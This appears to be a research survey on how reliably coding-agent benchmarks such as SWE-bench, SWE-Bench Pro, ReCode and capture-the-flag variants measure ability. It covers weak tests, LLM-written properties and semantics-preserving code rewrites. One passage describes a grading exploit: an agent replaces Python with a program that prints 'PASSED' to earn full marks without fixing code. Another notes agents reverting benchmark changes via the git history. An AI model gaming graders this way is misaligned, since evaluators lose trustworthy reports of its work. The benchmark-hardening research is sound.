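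Benchmarks for coding agents usually take their tests from real projects. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a repository and a problem report from GitHub, and must write a patch. The patch succeeds if the repository then passes its existing tests and the new tests its developers added with their own fix, the reference patch. The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate every incorrect patch.

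In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). They ran these tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both variables at once, so it accepted a patch that crashed when only one variable had missing values.

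They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. On the 26 of these in Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. The software that read the test logs also missed failures because it sometimes mistook a message for the name of a test. Together, the two problems let 345 wrong patches pass across both subsets.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code that each reference patch affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and more tests to reject them. Together, the added tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches for Verified from the 30 leading agents, whereas UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The top agent's resolve rate, the share of tasks for which its patch passes the tests, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

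Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required details of the reference patch. They corrected those tests before computing these results. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task asked for the Django web framework to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. A new test used a number as the password, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert it to a string. The reference patch does, but the researchers' summary of the task does not mention numeric passwords.

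In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks, under the rule that a task's text must state every behaviour its hidden tests check. Language models flagged suspect tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. When they changed a task's text, another engineer had to solve the task from the new text without seeing the original text or the reference patch. Dan and colleagues kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

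They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The table counts each of these 480 tasks once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 247 |
| Tests require behaviour that the text does not state | 141 |
| Tests are too weak or check incidental details | 34 |
| Text gives away part of the solution or tests | 22 |
| Text contradicts the tests | 15 |
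| Other | 21 |

The two largest groups consist mainly of defects that can make a correct patch fail. In one task, an agent had to list installed applications, and a hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the task text led agents to write "Sample.app". No configuration in the audit solved it until an engineer added the missing rule. Engineers repaired the text of 27 tasks. Every configuration had failed 18 of these before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. For a model this strong, nearly all of the measured failures on the old version could have been wrongful rejections (*r*).

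The 34 tasks with weak tests are probably an undercount. One audit compared each task's text with its tests and reference patch without running anything, and the other examined only failed runs, so it would have missed wrong patches that passed. SWE-ABS gives reason to suspect more weak tests, since its own tests lowered resolve rates by an average of 16.5 percentage points on 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro.

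Dan and colleagues also found a counterpart to the dictionary program. A scripted agent could replace Python itself with a program that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without editing any source code, because the original software graded a patch in the same environment where the agent had worked. The new version applies the patch to a clean copy and runs the tests there.

### Properties and generators written by language models

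Without a reference solution, an evaluator can ask a language model to write the properties and the generator. The model may write a trivial property that almost any program satisfies. For HumanEval problem 58, which asks for the distinct elements common to two lists, "the output is a list" is such a property. The model may also write a false property, which rejects correct programs. If it overlooked that the elements must be distinct, it might require each common element to appear as often as in the first list. For [3, 3] and [3], that property would require [3, 3] and reject the correct answer, [3].

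One false property will fail every correct program for a task once the generator draws an input that exposes the error. If a task has five properties, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 23%.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how often such tests raise false alarms. The study sampled 30 documented features from each of ten programs: two deep learning libraries, two databases, two pieces of system software, two compilers and two engines for running language models. It used Claude Opus 5 with two tools. Proptest-AI writes tests from the documentation alone and does not run them. Agentic-PBT, the agent by Maaz and colleagues, also reads the code, runs its tests and revises those that appear mistaken.

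Naziri and colleagues examined 30 distinct failures from each tool and found that only 9 of Agentic-PBT's (30%) and 4 of Proptest-AI's (13%) were real bugs. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (17–48% and 5–30%). The ten programs are mature and have relatively few bugs. In code that a model has just written, more of the failures would be real even if the properties were no better.

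Filtering the failures made the tests much more useful. In a larger search, another agent discarded false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Of 180 reports, maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Others had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones across all ten programs. In 156 of the 180 reports, the program returned a wrong result without crashing, so only an oracle could reveal the bug. For the job scheduler cronie, for example, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's timing rules. Using this model, the agent found that a job meant to run every second day from Sunday could also be scheduled for Monday.

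These results do not show how many bugs the tests missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asking agents to expose them with Hypothesis, using the documentation. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, and the weakest, Grok 4.1 Fast, found 42.1%. The researchers dropped or redesigned problems that two reference models both solved completely, so the bugs are harder to find than average.

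The share of bugs a model found depended on its instructions as well as its ability. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% of the bugs when told to write property-based tests for the documented behaviour. When simply asked for a failing test, it found 39.3%, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug.

Poor generators caused most of the misses that Jing and colleagues sampled. In 31% of them, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31% the range of values was wrong. Naziri and colleagues saw a similar problem in a test of the PostgreSQL database that discarded every query the server rejected, so it could not catch the server rejecting a valid one.

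Generators improve with tuning. In *Ephyra* (2026), coding agents wrote generators and properties in interactive sessions and tuned them against a metric. The resulting tests found 167 confirmed bugs in six systems, 135 of them in the databases SQLite and Turso.

Example-based tests remain a useful supplement to property-based tests. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds for 16 faulty HumanEval reference solutions. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The researchers had first removed tests with false properties or wrong expected values, so the comparison doesn't account for the effect of bad tests.

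An evaluator can look for bad properties by running them on programs known to be correct or faulty. A property that fails on a correct program is false, and one that no faulty program violates is probably trivial. Jing and colleagues use this check in their scoring, which credits a test only if it fails on a library with a bug and passes once the bug is fixed. The check requires a correct program, and anyone who has one could instead compare its outputs directly with those of the program being tested. Properties are still useful when a task allows several answers, such as a list in any order, because a direct comparison would reject all but one of them.

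## What happens when a task is reworded or its code rewritten without changing the answer?

Variants that keep the seed task's answer are the easiest kind to grade, because the seed task's tests also apply to them. This works only if the answer stays the same, and even a small edit can change what a line of code or a sentence means.

### Five transformations of one function

This function adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero:

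```python
def sum_odd(numbers):
    # Add up the odd numbers at even positions.
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total = total + numbers[i]
    return total
```

The function returns 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1]. An evaluator could ask a model to predict that result, repair a faulty version of the function, or write the function from its description. The table lists five common transformations, each with its metamorphic relation and a case where the relation fails.

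| Transformation | Example | Metamorphic relation | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total` becomes `id_0` throughout | The answer is the same apart from the names | The new name is already in use. If `i` becomes `total`, the function returns 9. |
| Reordering | `total + numbers[i]` becomes `numbers[i] + total` | The function's output is the same | The values are pieces of text, which `+` joins in the order given. |
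| Inserting code that never runs | A block under `if False:` | The output is the same, and a correct repair passes the same tests | The block assigns a value to `len`. Python then treats `len` as a local variable in the whole function, and `len(numbers)` crashes. |
| Changing comments | The comment disappears or becomes misleading | The output is the same, and a correct repair passes the same tests | The comment is the only description of what the model has to write. |
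| Paraphrasing the instructions | "Add up the odd numbers whose index is even" | A correct program passes the same tests | The new text says "in even places". A reader who counts from one gets 1 instead of 12. |

Renaming is safe when the evaluator can find every use of a name. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which examines how far models rely on names, therefore separates self-contained snippets from those that use names defined elsewhere. The function above is self-contained, but another file might call it as `sum_odd(numbers=[5, 8, 7, 1])`, and that call would fail if the evaluator renamed `numbers`.

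The category "code that never runs" should not include added print statements, although the review by Asgari and colleagues includes them. A print statement does run, and it would break any test that reads the program's printed output.

Evaluators can catch many of these mistakes by running the seed task's tests on both versions of the code. They can't run a paraphrase, so a person or another model has to judge whether it still describes the same task.

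### ReCode

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was an early benchmark of this kind for models that write code. It applied more than 30 transformations to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Some changed the description by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. Others changed the style of the function's name, for instance from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`. To test rewritten code, *ReCode* transformed the first half of the reference solution and had the model complete the rest.

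Human annotators judged that over 90% of the changed prompts kept their meaning, so up to 10% may not have. In one example, "4 characters long in a string" became "4 character long in a chain", and a programmer might not guess that "chain" means "string".

ReCode's main score measures worst-case performance. For each problem and transformation, the evaluator draws *s* random variants, and the model gets credit only if it solves all of them. This score can fall even if the model is not sensitive to wording. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five variants solves all five only 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues also counted changes in both directions, including problems that a model failed in their original form but solved in a variant.

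The models tested, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, are long obsolete. All were most sensitive to changes in code syntax, but a paraphrase could also cause a failure. One task was to check whether all the numbers in a list were different. InCoder solved the original, but when given a paraphrase, it wrote a program that returned the opposite answer.

### What researchers have tested

Asgari and colleagues found 121 transformations in the 45 studies they reviewed, which date from 2019 to September 2024. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, inserted dead code in 64.5%, and changes to loops, branches and other control flow in 58%. Few studies changed comments or replaced one library call with an equivalent one. Asgari and colleagues also call for more work on how transformations interact.

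Most of this evidence concerns models that classify or label code. The most common tasks are deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing and predicting a function's name, at 29% of studies each. Program repair accounts for 4.5%, and only one study reports pass@1. Java appears in 33 studies and JavaScript in five. CodeBERT, the most common model, appears in 15 studies, and GPT-style models appear in only five. The review therefore shows little about how current models behave when they write or repair programs. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) addresses part of this gap with eight transformations for testing program repair in Java.

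Some studies choose variants by applying transformations at random, while others search for variants that make the model fail. One used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the sequences of changes that lower the model's score most. A failure found by searching proves that the model can fail on an equivalent version of a task, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rewrites would cause failures.

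### Sixteen security puzzles in 24 versions

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a program or system with a deliberate weakness. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) turned each of 16 such Python puzzles into a family of 24 versions. All versions in a family have the same weakness and the same basic solution, unlike the variants in Turbulence.

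The study used two puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 14 from InterCode, chosen from those that four earlier models could solve reliably. This selection explains the high success rate on the originals, and it means that scores on the variants could fall a lot but could hardly rise.

Their tool can rename all the variables, functions and classes. It can also insert loops, conditionals, functions or comments that don't affect the result, or a combination of all four. The combination uses less of each kind, so the program stays about as long as it would with only one. A separate program can obfuscate the code by encrypting its text strings and compressing the whole file. The choices are renaming or not, one of five insertions or none, and obfuscation or not, which gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions including the original. The tool uses each puzzle's known solution to confirm that the new versions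 are still solvable.

Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Four also ran at a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration ran five times on each version, for a total of 24,960 runs, or 1,040 for each cell of the table below. A run failed if the agent submitted three wrong flags or used up 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The InterCode puzzles also had a limit of 50 messages.

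| Inserted code | Original names (%) | Renamed (%) | Obfuscated (%) | Renamed and obfuscated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 96.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Conditionals | 95.1 | 91.0 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Functions | 94.3 | 89.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Loops | 88.5 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| All four | 64.0 | 55.7 | 24.7 | 24.2 |

Renaming and misleading comments made almost no difference by themselves. The large losses came from the combined insertions (90% confidence interval 58.9% to 69.2%) and from obfuscation (22.8% to 33.9%).

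Even these low figures overstate the agents' ability. Three of the 16 puzzles can be solved just by running the program, sometimes with an input, and agents solved nearly every version of those three, obfuscated or not. Assuming they solved every version, their success rate on the other 13 puzzles was only about 56% after combined insertions and 12% after obfuscation.

The high reasoning setting had little effect. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, made Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max slightly worse, and left Kimi K2 about the same. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, but most other configurations had similar results.

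### Why combined changes can hurt more

Inserting only comments lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, only conditionals by 2.9, only functions by 3.7 and only loops by 9.5. If each removed the same share of successes when combined with the others, inserting all four would leave a success rate of about 82%. The actual rate was 64.0%, even though the combined version contained less of each.

One likely reason is that the extra work adds up while the token limit stays fixed. Across all configurations, agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original puzzles and 4,535 after renaming, but 8,776 after combined insertions, as they searched for the relevant lines and read the code around them. Suppose a puzzle takes 80,000 tokens and each of two complications adds 70,000. With a limit of 200,000, an agent can finish the puzzle with either complication, which takes 150,000 tokens, but runs out before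 finishing with both, which would take 220,000.

Complications can also make each other worse. The tool inserts loops first, then conditionals, functions and comments, so a later insertion may end up inside an earlier one. Renaming lowered scores by only 0.7 points on the original puzzles, but by 8.3 points after the combined insertions. This is probably because meaningful names help an agent tell the original code from the insertions.

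Of the failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit, 1.1% after three wrong flags and 1% at the message limit. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the transformations mostly made agents work harder and rarely led them to a wrong answer. That is plausible, but an agent that is making no progress may also keep going until it runs out of tokens. In one failed run on an obfuscated puzzle, an error in the agent's own script led to several ineffective attempts that used much of the budget. Only runs with a higher token limit could show how many agents were close to a solution. The 64.0% is best read as the success rate within 200,000 tokens.

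### Counting flips as well as averages

Averages can hide changes that cancel out. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) gave two small open models descriptions of digital circuits and had them write assertions, which are properties that a circuit must satisfy. Aditi rewrote 40 descriptions by reordering the parts of a condition, renaming identifiers, or adding redundant parentheses. The table shows what happened to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's 295 assertions after renaming.

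| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 128 | 31 | 159 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 76 | 136 |
| Total | 188 | 107 | 295 |

Let *N* be the number of items, *B* the number right before the change, *L* the number that went from right to wrong, and *G* the number that went from wrong to right. Then

change in accuracy = (*G* − *L*) / *N* = 29/295, or 9.8 points

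share of right answers lost = *L* / *B* = 31/159, or 19.5%

flip rate = (*L* + *G*) / *N* = 91/295, or 30.8%.

After renaming, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%, even though almost a fifth of the model's previously correct assertions became wrong. An engineer who looked only at the average would miss these losses. Aditi suggests that the original names may have misled the model in some cases and helped it in others. Across both models and all three transformations, between 9.7% and 27.0% of right answers became wrong. Adding redundant parentheses did the most damage, although it only makes the grouping more explicit.

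With 40 descriptions, the changes in accuracy are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for five of the six combinations of model and transformation. Both models are also far weaker than current ones. When scores are nearly perfect, fewer flips can cancel out in the overall score. In the capture-the-flag experiment, 2.0% of runs failed on the originals and 2.7% failed after renaming, so at most 4.7% of paired runs could have flipped, even if no pair failed on both versions.

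Flips between pass and fail also need a baseline, because some occur even when the task is unchanged. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% for *p* = 0.9. Aditi reduced this variation by using temperature 0. For agents whose results vary more, an evaluator should run the original task twice and check whether the variant produces more flips than the repeat does.

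*Change2Task* (2026) tested four agent configurations on larger tasks. Each made three attempts at each of 200 repository tasks and three at a regenerated version of each task, which gave 2,400 pairs of results. The agents succeeded in 975 attempts at the originals and 977 at the regenerated versions, a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. In 133 pairs they solved only the original, and in 135 only the regenerated version, so the outcomes differed in 11.2% of pairs. Some of these differences would have occurred even if the agents had attempted the original task twice.

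### Rewording the instructions to a coding agent

A paraphrase can make a task easier by adding information. In an example from Akhond and Uddin (2025), *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, a function had to return "a set of strings". The model returned a list and failed. After a rewording that put more stress on the set, it returned a set and passed. Akhond and Uddin accept a paraphrase if a language model rates its similarity to the original at 0.8 or more. Such a score can stay high even when a single word that matters has changed, such as "positions" to "places". The audit of SWE-Bench Pro used a stronger check, in which an engineer who had not seen the original text had to solve the task from the new one.

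In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) built 381 families from tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to separate style from information. They sorted each task's sentences into types, such as observed failure, desired behaviour and steps to reproduce the problem. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the text in the casual style of real requests to coding agents. Another model checked every rewrite, and two people checked a sample of 100.

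When the rewritten text kept all the information, style had little effect. Across four models, resolve rates on bug fixes changed by −1.6 to +0.9 percentage points, averaging zero. Resolve rates on feature requests fell by an average of 1.8 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

Removing information mattered more. Kim and colleagues also gave seven models short requests containing only the problem statement and sometimes extras such as links or dates. Resolve rates fell by 6.4 points on average, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second. For bug fixes, leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the resolve rate by 8.0 points. The hidden tests still check that behaviour, so the agent may have to guess it when the request leaves it out. Because the two versions no longer specify exactly the same task, the drop is not strictly a failure of robustness.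 The seven models did not include the strongest ones available at the time.

Wording can also change how much work an agent does without changing its success rate. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, gave agents 24 coding tasks with 18 versions of the instructions. Telling the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 in six open models. In a larger follow-up, agents succeeded in 95.2% of runs with this instruction and 96.5% without it. Repeating the task word for word hardly changed the amount of reasoning, so prompt length did not cause the increase. Under a tight token limit like the one in the capture-the-flag experiment, the extra reasoning could have turned successes into failures.

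When a task was ambiguous, an agent encouraged to save effort by stopping early failed in three of five runs, compared with none of five under the standard instructions. It had not opened the requirements file in the repository, which contained the missing details.

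## Do coding agents still fix bugs when the repository is rewritten?

An agent can read a short puzzle program in full, but a software repository may have hundreds of files, and the agent must find the right one before it can fix a bug. Three studies from 2026 rewrote repositories without changing what the code does, then had agents try to fix the same bugs. Success rates fell by about 2 percentage points on average when files, classes and functions kept their names, and by 6 points or more when the rewriting disguised names or moved code to other files.

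### What a SWE-bench task contains

All three studies used SWE-bench tasks or close relatives. In each one, the agent starts from an issue (a problem report on GitHub) and the code as it was before the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests that then grade the agent's patch:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch.
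- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must keep passing, which shows that the patch broke nothing else they cover.

One task is to fix a bug in the web framework Django. If a database field called `status` has a fixed list of choices, Django creates a method `get_status_display()` that returns the readable label of the current choice. According to the issue, this overwrote any method with that name that the programmer had already written. The fix is to check whether the method exists before creating it.

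The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to Yu and colleagues. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which software developers checked before they were selected. The programmer and blogger Willison counted 231 Django tasks among them, so results on Verified depend heavily on one project. SWE-Bench Pro covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, according to the Center for AI Safety's overview, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

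### Why a safe rewrite can break a repository

Python's `for` loop shows how a rewrite can be safe in one function but not in a whole repository. The loop `for page in pages: show(page)` does the same as this longer version:

```python
pages_left = iter(pages)
while True:
    try:
        page = next(pages_left)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    show(page)
```

The two versions are clearly equivalent in a self-contained function, but a file in a repository may define its own function called `next`, perhaps to turn to the next page, or import one from another file. The longer version would then call the wrong function.

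Other rewrites depend on information that is even harder to find. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe if the variables hold numbers but not if they hold text, and Python code often doesn't state which. Adding an unused method can also change a program's behaviour, because programs can inspect their own structure and some frameworks, such as Pydantic, restrict what a class may contain.

These cases are rare, but Mahmud and colleagues point out that one variant of a repository can contain thousands of changes. A rule that failed at one place in a thousand would therefore break most variants of that size. Their software skips any place where it cannot establish that a change is safe.

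### A language for random repositories

Mahmud and colleagues wrote a small programming language, VDL (Variant Distribution Language), for describing how to rewrite a repository at random. A VDL program takes a repository and returns a changed copy. It can use loops and conditions, draw random numbers, and pick random items from a set. Only the `rewrite` command changes code. It applies a transformation at chosen places in a source file and never touches the tests.

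If each transformation preserves behaviour, any sequence of them does too, so the task stays the same in every repository that a VDL program can produce. The program also determines how likely each variant is, so an agent's average score over random variants is well defined, although another VDL program could give a different average.

The study used one such program, the "untargeted generator", which receives no feedback about where agents fail. It builds each variant in four steps:

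1. Pick 3 of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each one, draw a random number *p* between 0 and 1.
3. Select every file that the reference patch changes, and each other source file with probability *p*.
4. In each selected file, find the places where the transformation applies and rewrite a random 70% of them, rounding up.

Suppose a repository has 200 source files, the reference patch changes one of them, and *p* is 0.3. The generator selects about 61 files. If it is transforming `for` loops and a selected file has ten suitable loops, it rewrites seven of them.

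Two of the transformations plant decoys. For these, the model under evaluation first lists the method names and pieces of text that the issue mentions. The generator picks up to five of these keywords and repeats steps 3 and 4 for each, but stops adding files once it has ten. About 40% of random selections include at least one decoy transformation. Because each model supplies its own keywords, the models in the study faced slightly different variants.

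| Transformation | What it does | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Switch branches | Negates an `if` condition and swaps the two branches | Skips an `else` branch that is itself another `if` |
| Rewrite `for` loops | Uses `iter` and `next`, as above | Skips code where these names have another meaning |
| Split conditions | Turns `if A and B` into two nested `if` statements | Copies any `else` branch to both levels |
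| Swap comparisons | Turns `a < b` into `b > a` | Skips chains such as `a < b < c` |
| Unroll `while` loops | Writes out one round before an inner copy of the loop | Skips loops with an `else` branch |
| Double negation | Turns `if x` into `if not not (x)` | Skips conditions that already begin with `not` |
| Swap operands | Turns `a + b` into `b + a` | Requires types for which the order does not matter |
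| Rename local variables | Uses a synonym or five random letters | Skips parameters, loop variables and reassigned variables |
| Always-true condition | Puts a block of code under a condition that always holds | Leaves a function's opening description in place |
| Redundant error handling | Catches errors in a block and raises them again | Skips code that has redefined `Exception` |
| Dead code | Adds a block under `if False:` | Goes after a function's opening description |
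| Dead string (decoy) | Stores text from the issue in a variable that nothing reads | Skips functions that inspect their own variables |
| Dead method (decoy) | Adds a method with a name from the issue and a body that never runs | Skips classes that control their own contents |
| Split strings | Turns `"timeout"` into `"time" + "out"` | Skips strings shorter than four characters |

The renaming is so restricted that it would leave the earlier `sum_odd` function unchanged, because `numbers` is a parameter, `i` is a loop variable, and `total` is assigned in two places.

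Mahmud and colleagues checked the transformations in two ways. They applied each one separately at every suitable place in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. They also kept a variant only if the task's own fail-to-pass tests still failed and its pass-to-pass tests still passed. Both checks could miss a change in behaviour that no test covers.

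The study's main measure is "degradation". Let pᵢ(C) be the probability that an agent solves task *i* when it starts from repository C. For that task,

Δᵢ = pᵢ(original repository) − average of pᵢ(C) over the generator's variants.

Mahmud and colleagues estimated degradation by running the agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 variants. For a fixed number of runs, using a different variant each time gives the most precise average across variants. An agent that succeeds 18 times on the original and 16 times on the variants has a degradation of 0.90 − 0.80, or 10 percentage points.

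### Small drops and no stable ranking

The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro, all of which Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three models with downloadable weights: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model ran in two scaffolds: mini-SWE agent, which provides only a command line, and OpenCode, which adds tools for searching and editing and can hand parts of the work to subagents. Each model attempted each task 40 times in each scaffold, for a total of 54 × 4 × 2 × 40 = 17,280 runs.

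The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, each of which is one model in one scaffold on one benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 6. If rewriting made no difference, only about one of the 16 intervals should exclude zero. However, these intervals are approximate, and an exact bound would have a margin of 7 to 8 points, too wide to establish a drop in any configuration.

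The table averages over the four models.

| Scaffold and benchmark | Success on originals (%) | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, Verified | 89.05 | 1.25 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.20 | 1.65 |
| mini-SWE agent, Pro | 76.35 | 1.88 |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.33 | 3.65 |

The overall average drop is about 2.1 points. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust, but its advantage on Verified is only 0.4 points. On Pro, its average drop comes almost entirely from Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 6.7 points, the largest drop in the study. The other three models lost about 0.3 points on average.

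The most robust model differed by scaffold and benchmark. On Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of any model in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) but the largest in OpenCode (5.2 points). On Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the study's largest drop in mini-SWE agent but the smallest of the four models in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged robustness frontier". Some of these changes in ranking are probably due to chance, since ten of the 16 intervals include zero. Either way, a model's robustness score in one set-up is a poor predictor of its score in another.

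The ranking by success rate, by contrast, hardly changed. Only MiniMax and Qwen swapped places, in OpenCode on Pro, where they were 0.2 points apart on the originals.

Three of the 26 Pro tasks account for roughly two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2.5 points on average on the other 23. One of the three comes from Element, a chat program written mostly in TypeScript. The transformations change only Python files, so they probably never touched the code the agent had to repair and may have had little to do with the drop on that task.

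Results for single tasks are too noisy to show which ones are fragile. With 20 runs each on the original and rewritten repositories, only differences of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from noise, and just 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold reached statistical significance. One of those 14 was an improvement, with MiniMax in OpenCode doing 55 points better on variants of a task from the plotting library seaborn. The overall trend is clearer, with success falling in 142 combinations and rising in 80. If rewriting had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

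### Higher costs and agents that undid the changes

The rewriting affected cost more consistently than success. On Verified, successful runs cost up to 23.0% more on the variants, with increases in all eight configurations, while steps rose by at most 9.9%. A likely reason is that the files were longer, so the agent usually had more text to process at each step. On Pro, the four OpenCode configurations became more expensive, while costs in mini-SWE agent hardly changed.

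Claude Opus 4.5 reacted differently from the other models. In mini-SWE agent on Verified, it took about 20% fewer steps on the variants but wrote twice as much per step, and its costs rose by 4%. The step count alone would make the variants look easier for it than the original tasks.

Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 runs closely. They picked many of these for unusual results, so the runs show what can happen but not how often. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a term from the issue and was misled by dead strings containing the same term. In another, Kimi noticed a split string but wrongly blamed it for a failing test, then submitted a faulty patch without trying to correct it.

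Some agents undid the rewriting. While working on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax saw in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. Agents did this often before the study limited the decoys to five keywords and ten files. When an agent restores the original code, the run mostly tests the original task, which tends to make the measured drop too small.

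### A repository under new names

In SchrodingerRepo, the agent works on a disguised repository. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, suspected that agents do well on SWE-bench partly because they remember its public and widely used repositories. They therefore tried to remove whatever an agent might recognise, using four levels of change:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing. An engineer reviews the result.
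2. Files, modules, classes, functions and variables that belong to the repository get new names.
3. Functions, classes and methods appear in a different order within their files. The software works out which definitions must come before others and picks a random order that respects this.
4. A coding agent rewrites the code near the bug in a different form but leaves the bug in place.

At level 2, the software splits names into words and replaces each word consistently. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. A translator between the agent and the repository shows the agent the new names and converts its commands back to the real ones, so no files change, unlike in the renaming by Mahmud and colleagues. A missed reference therefore cannot break the program, but a mistranslated command could still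 hinder the agent.

Levels 3 and 4 affect only the files or code that the reference patch changes, which limits the work of preparing variants. Chen and colleagues ran each task's tests on these rewritten repositories, and reviewers inspected 100 random tasks at each level. In a control on newer tasks, the success rate did not fall.

Every model used mini-SWE agent and could take at most 250 actions. Each task had three rewritten versions, made with different random seeds, and the scores are averages over the three. GPT 5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash attempted all 500 Verified tasks. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 for which Chen and colleagues had found the strongest evidence of memorization. The table gives success rates in percent.

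| Version of the task | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Reworded issue | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 | – |
| New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 | – |
| New order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 | – |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 | – |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 | 42.3 |
| Drop with all four (points) | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 14.4 |

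New names caused most of the drop in scores. On their own, they lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score as much as all four changes together, and they lowered GPT 5.1's by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for all four. Only GPT-5.4-mini fits Chen and colleagues' description of the effect as spread over several levels, since it lost 6.4 points with new names and 11.2 with all four changes. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model's score, in line with the small effects of style in the RealSWE experiment.

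The disguise also made the work much longer.

| Model | Actions per task, original | Actions, all four changes | Input tokens, original | Input tokens, all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 20.5 | 33.1 | 178,000 | 466,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 19.8 | 66,000 | 234,000 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 | 99.8 | 1,047,000 | 3,702,000 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 51.0 | 92.4 | 1,142,000 | 2,695,000 |

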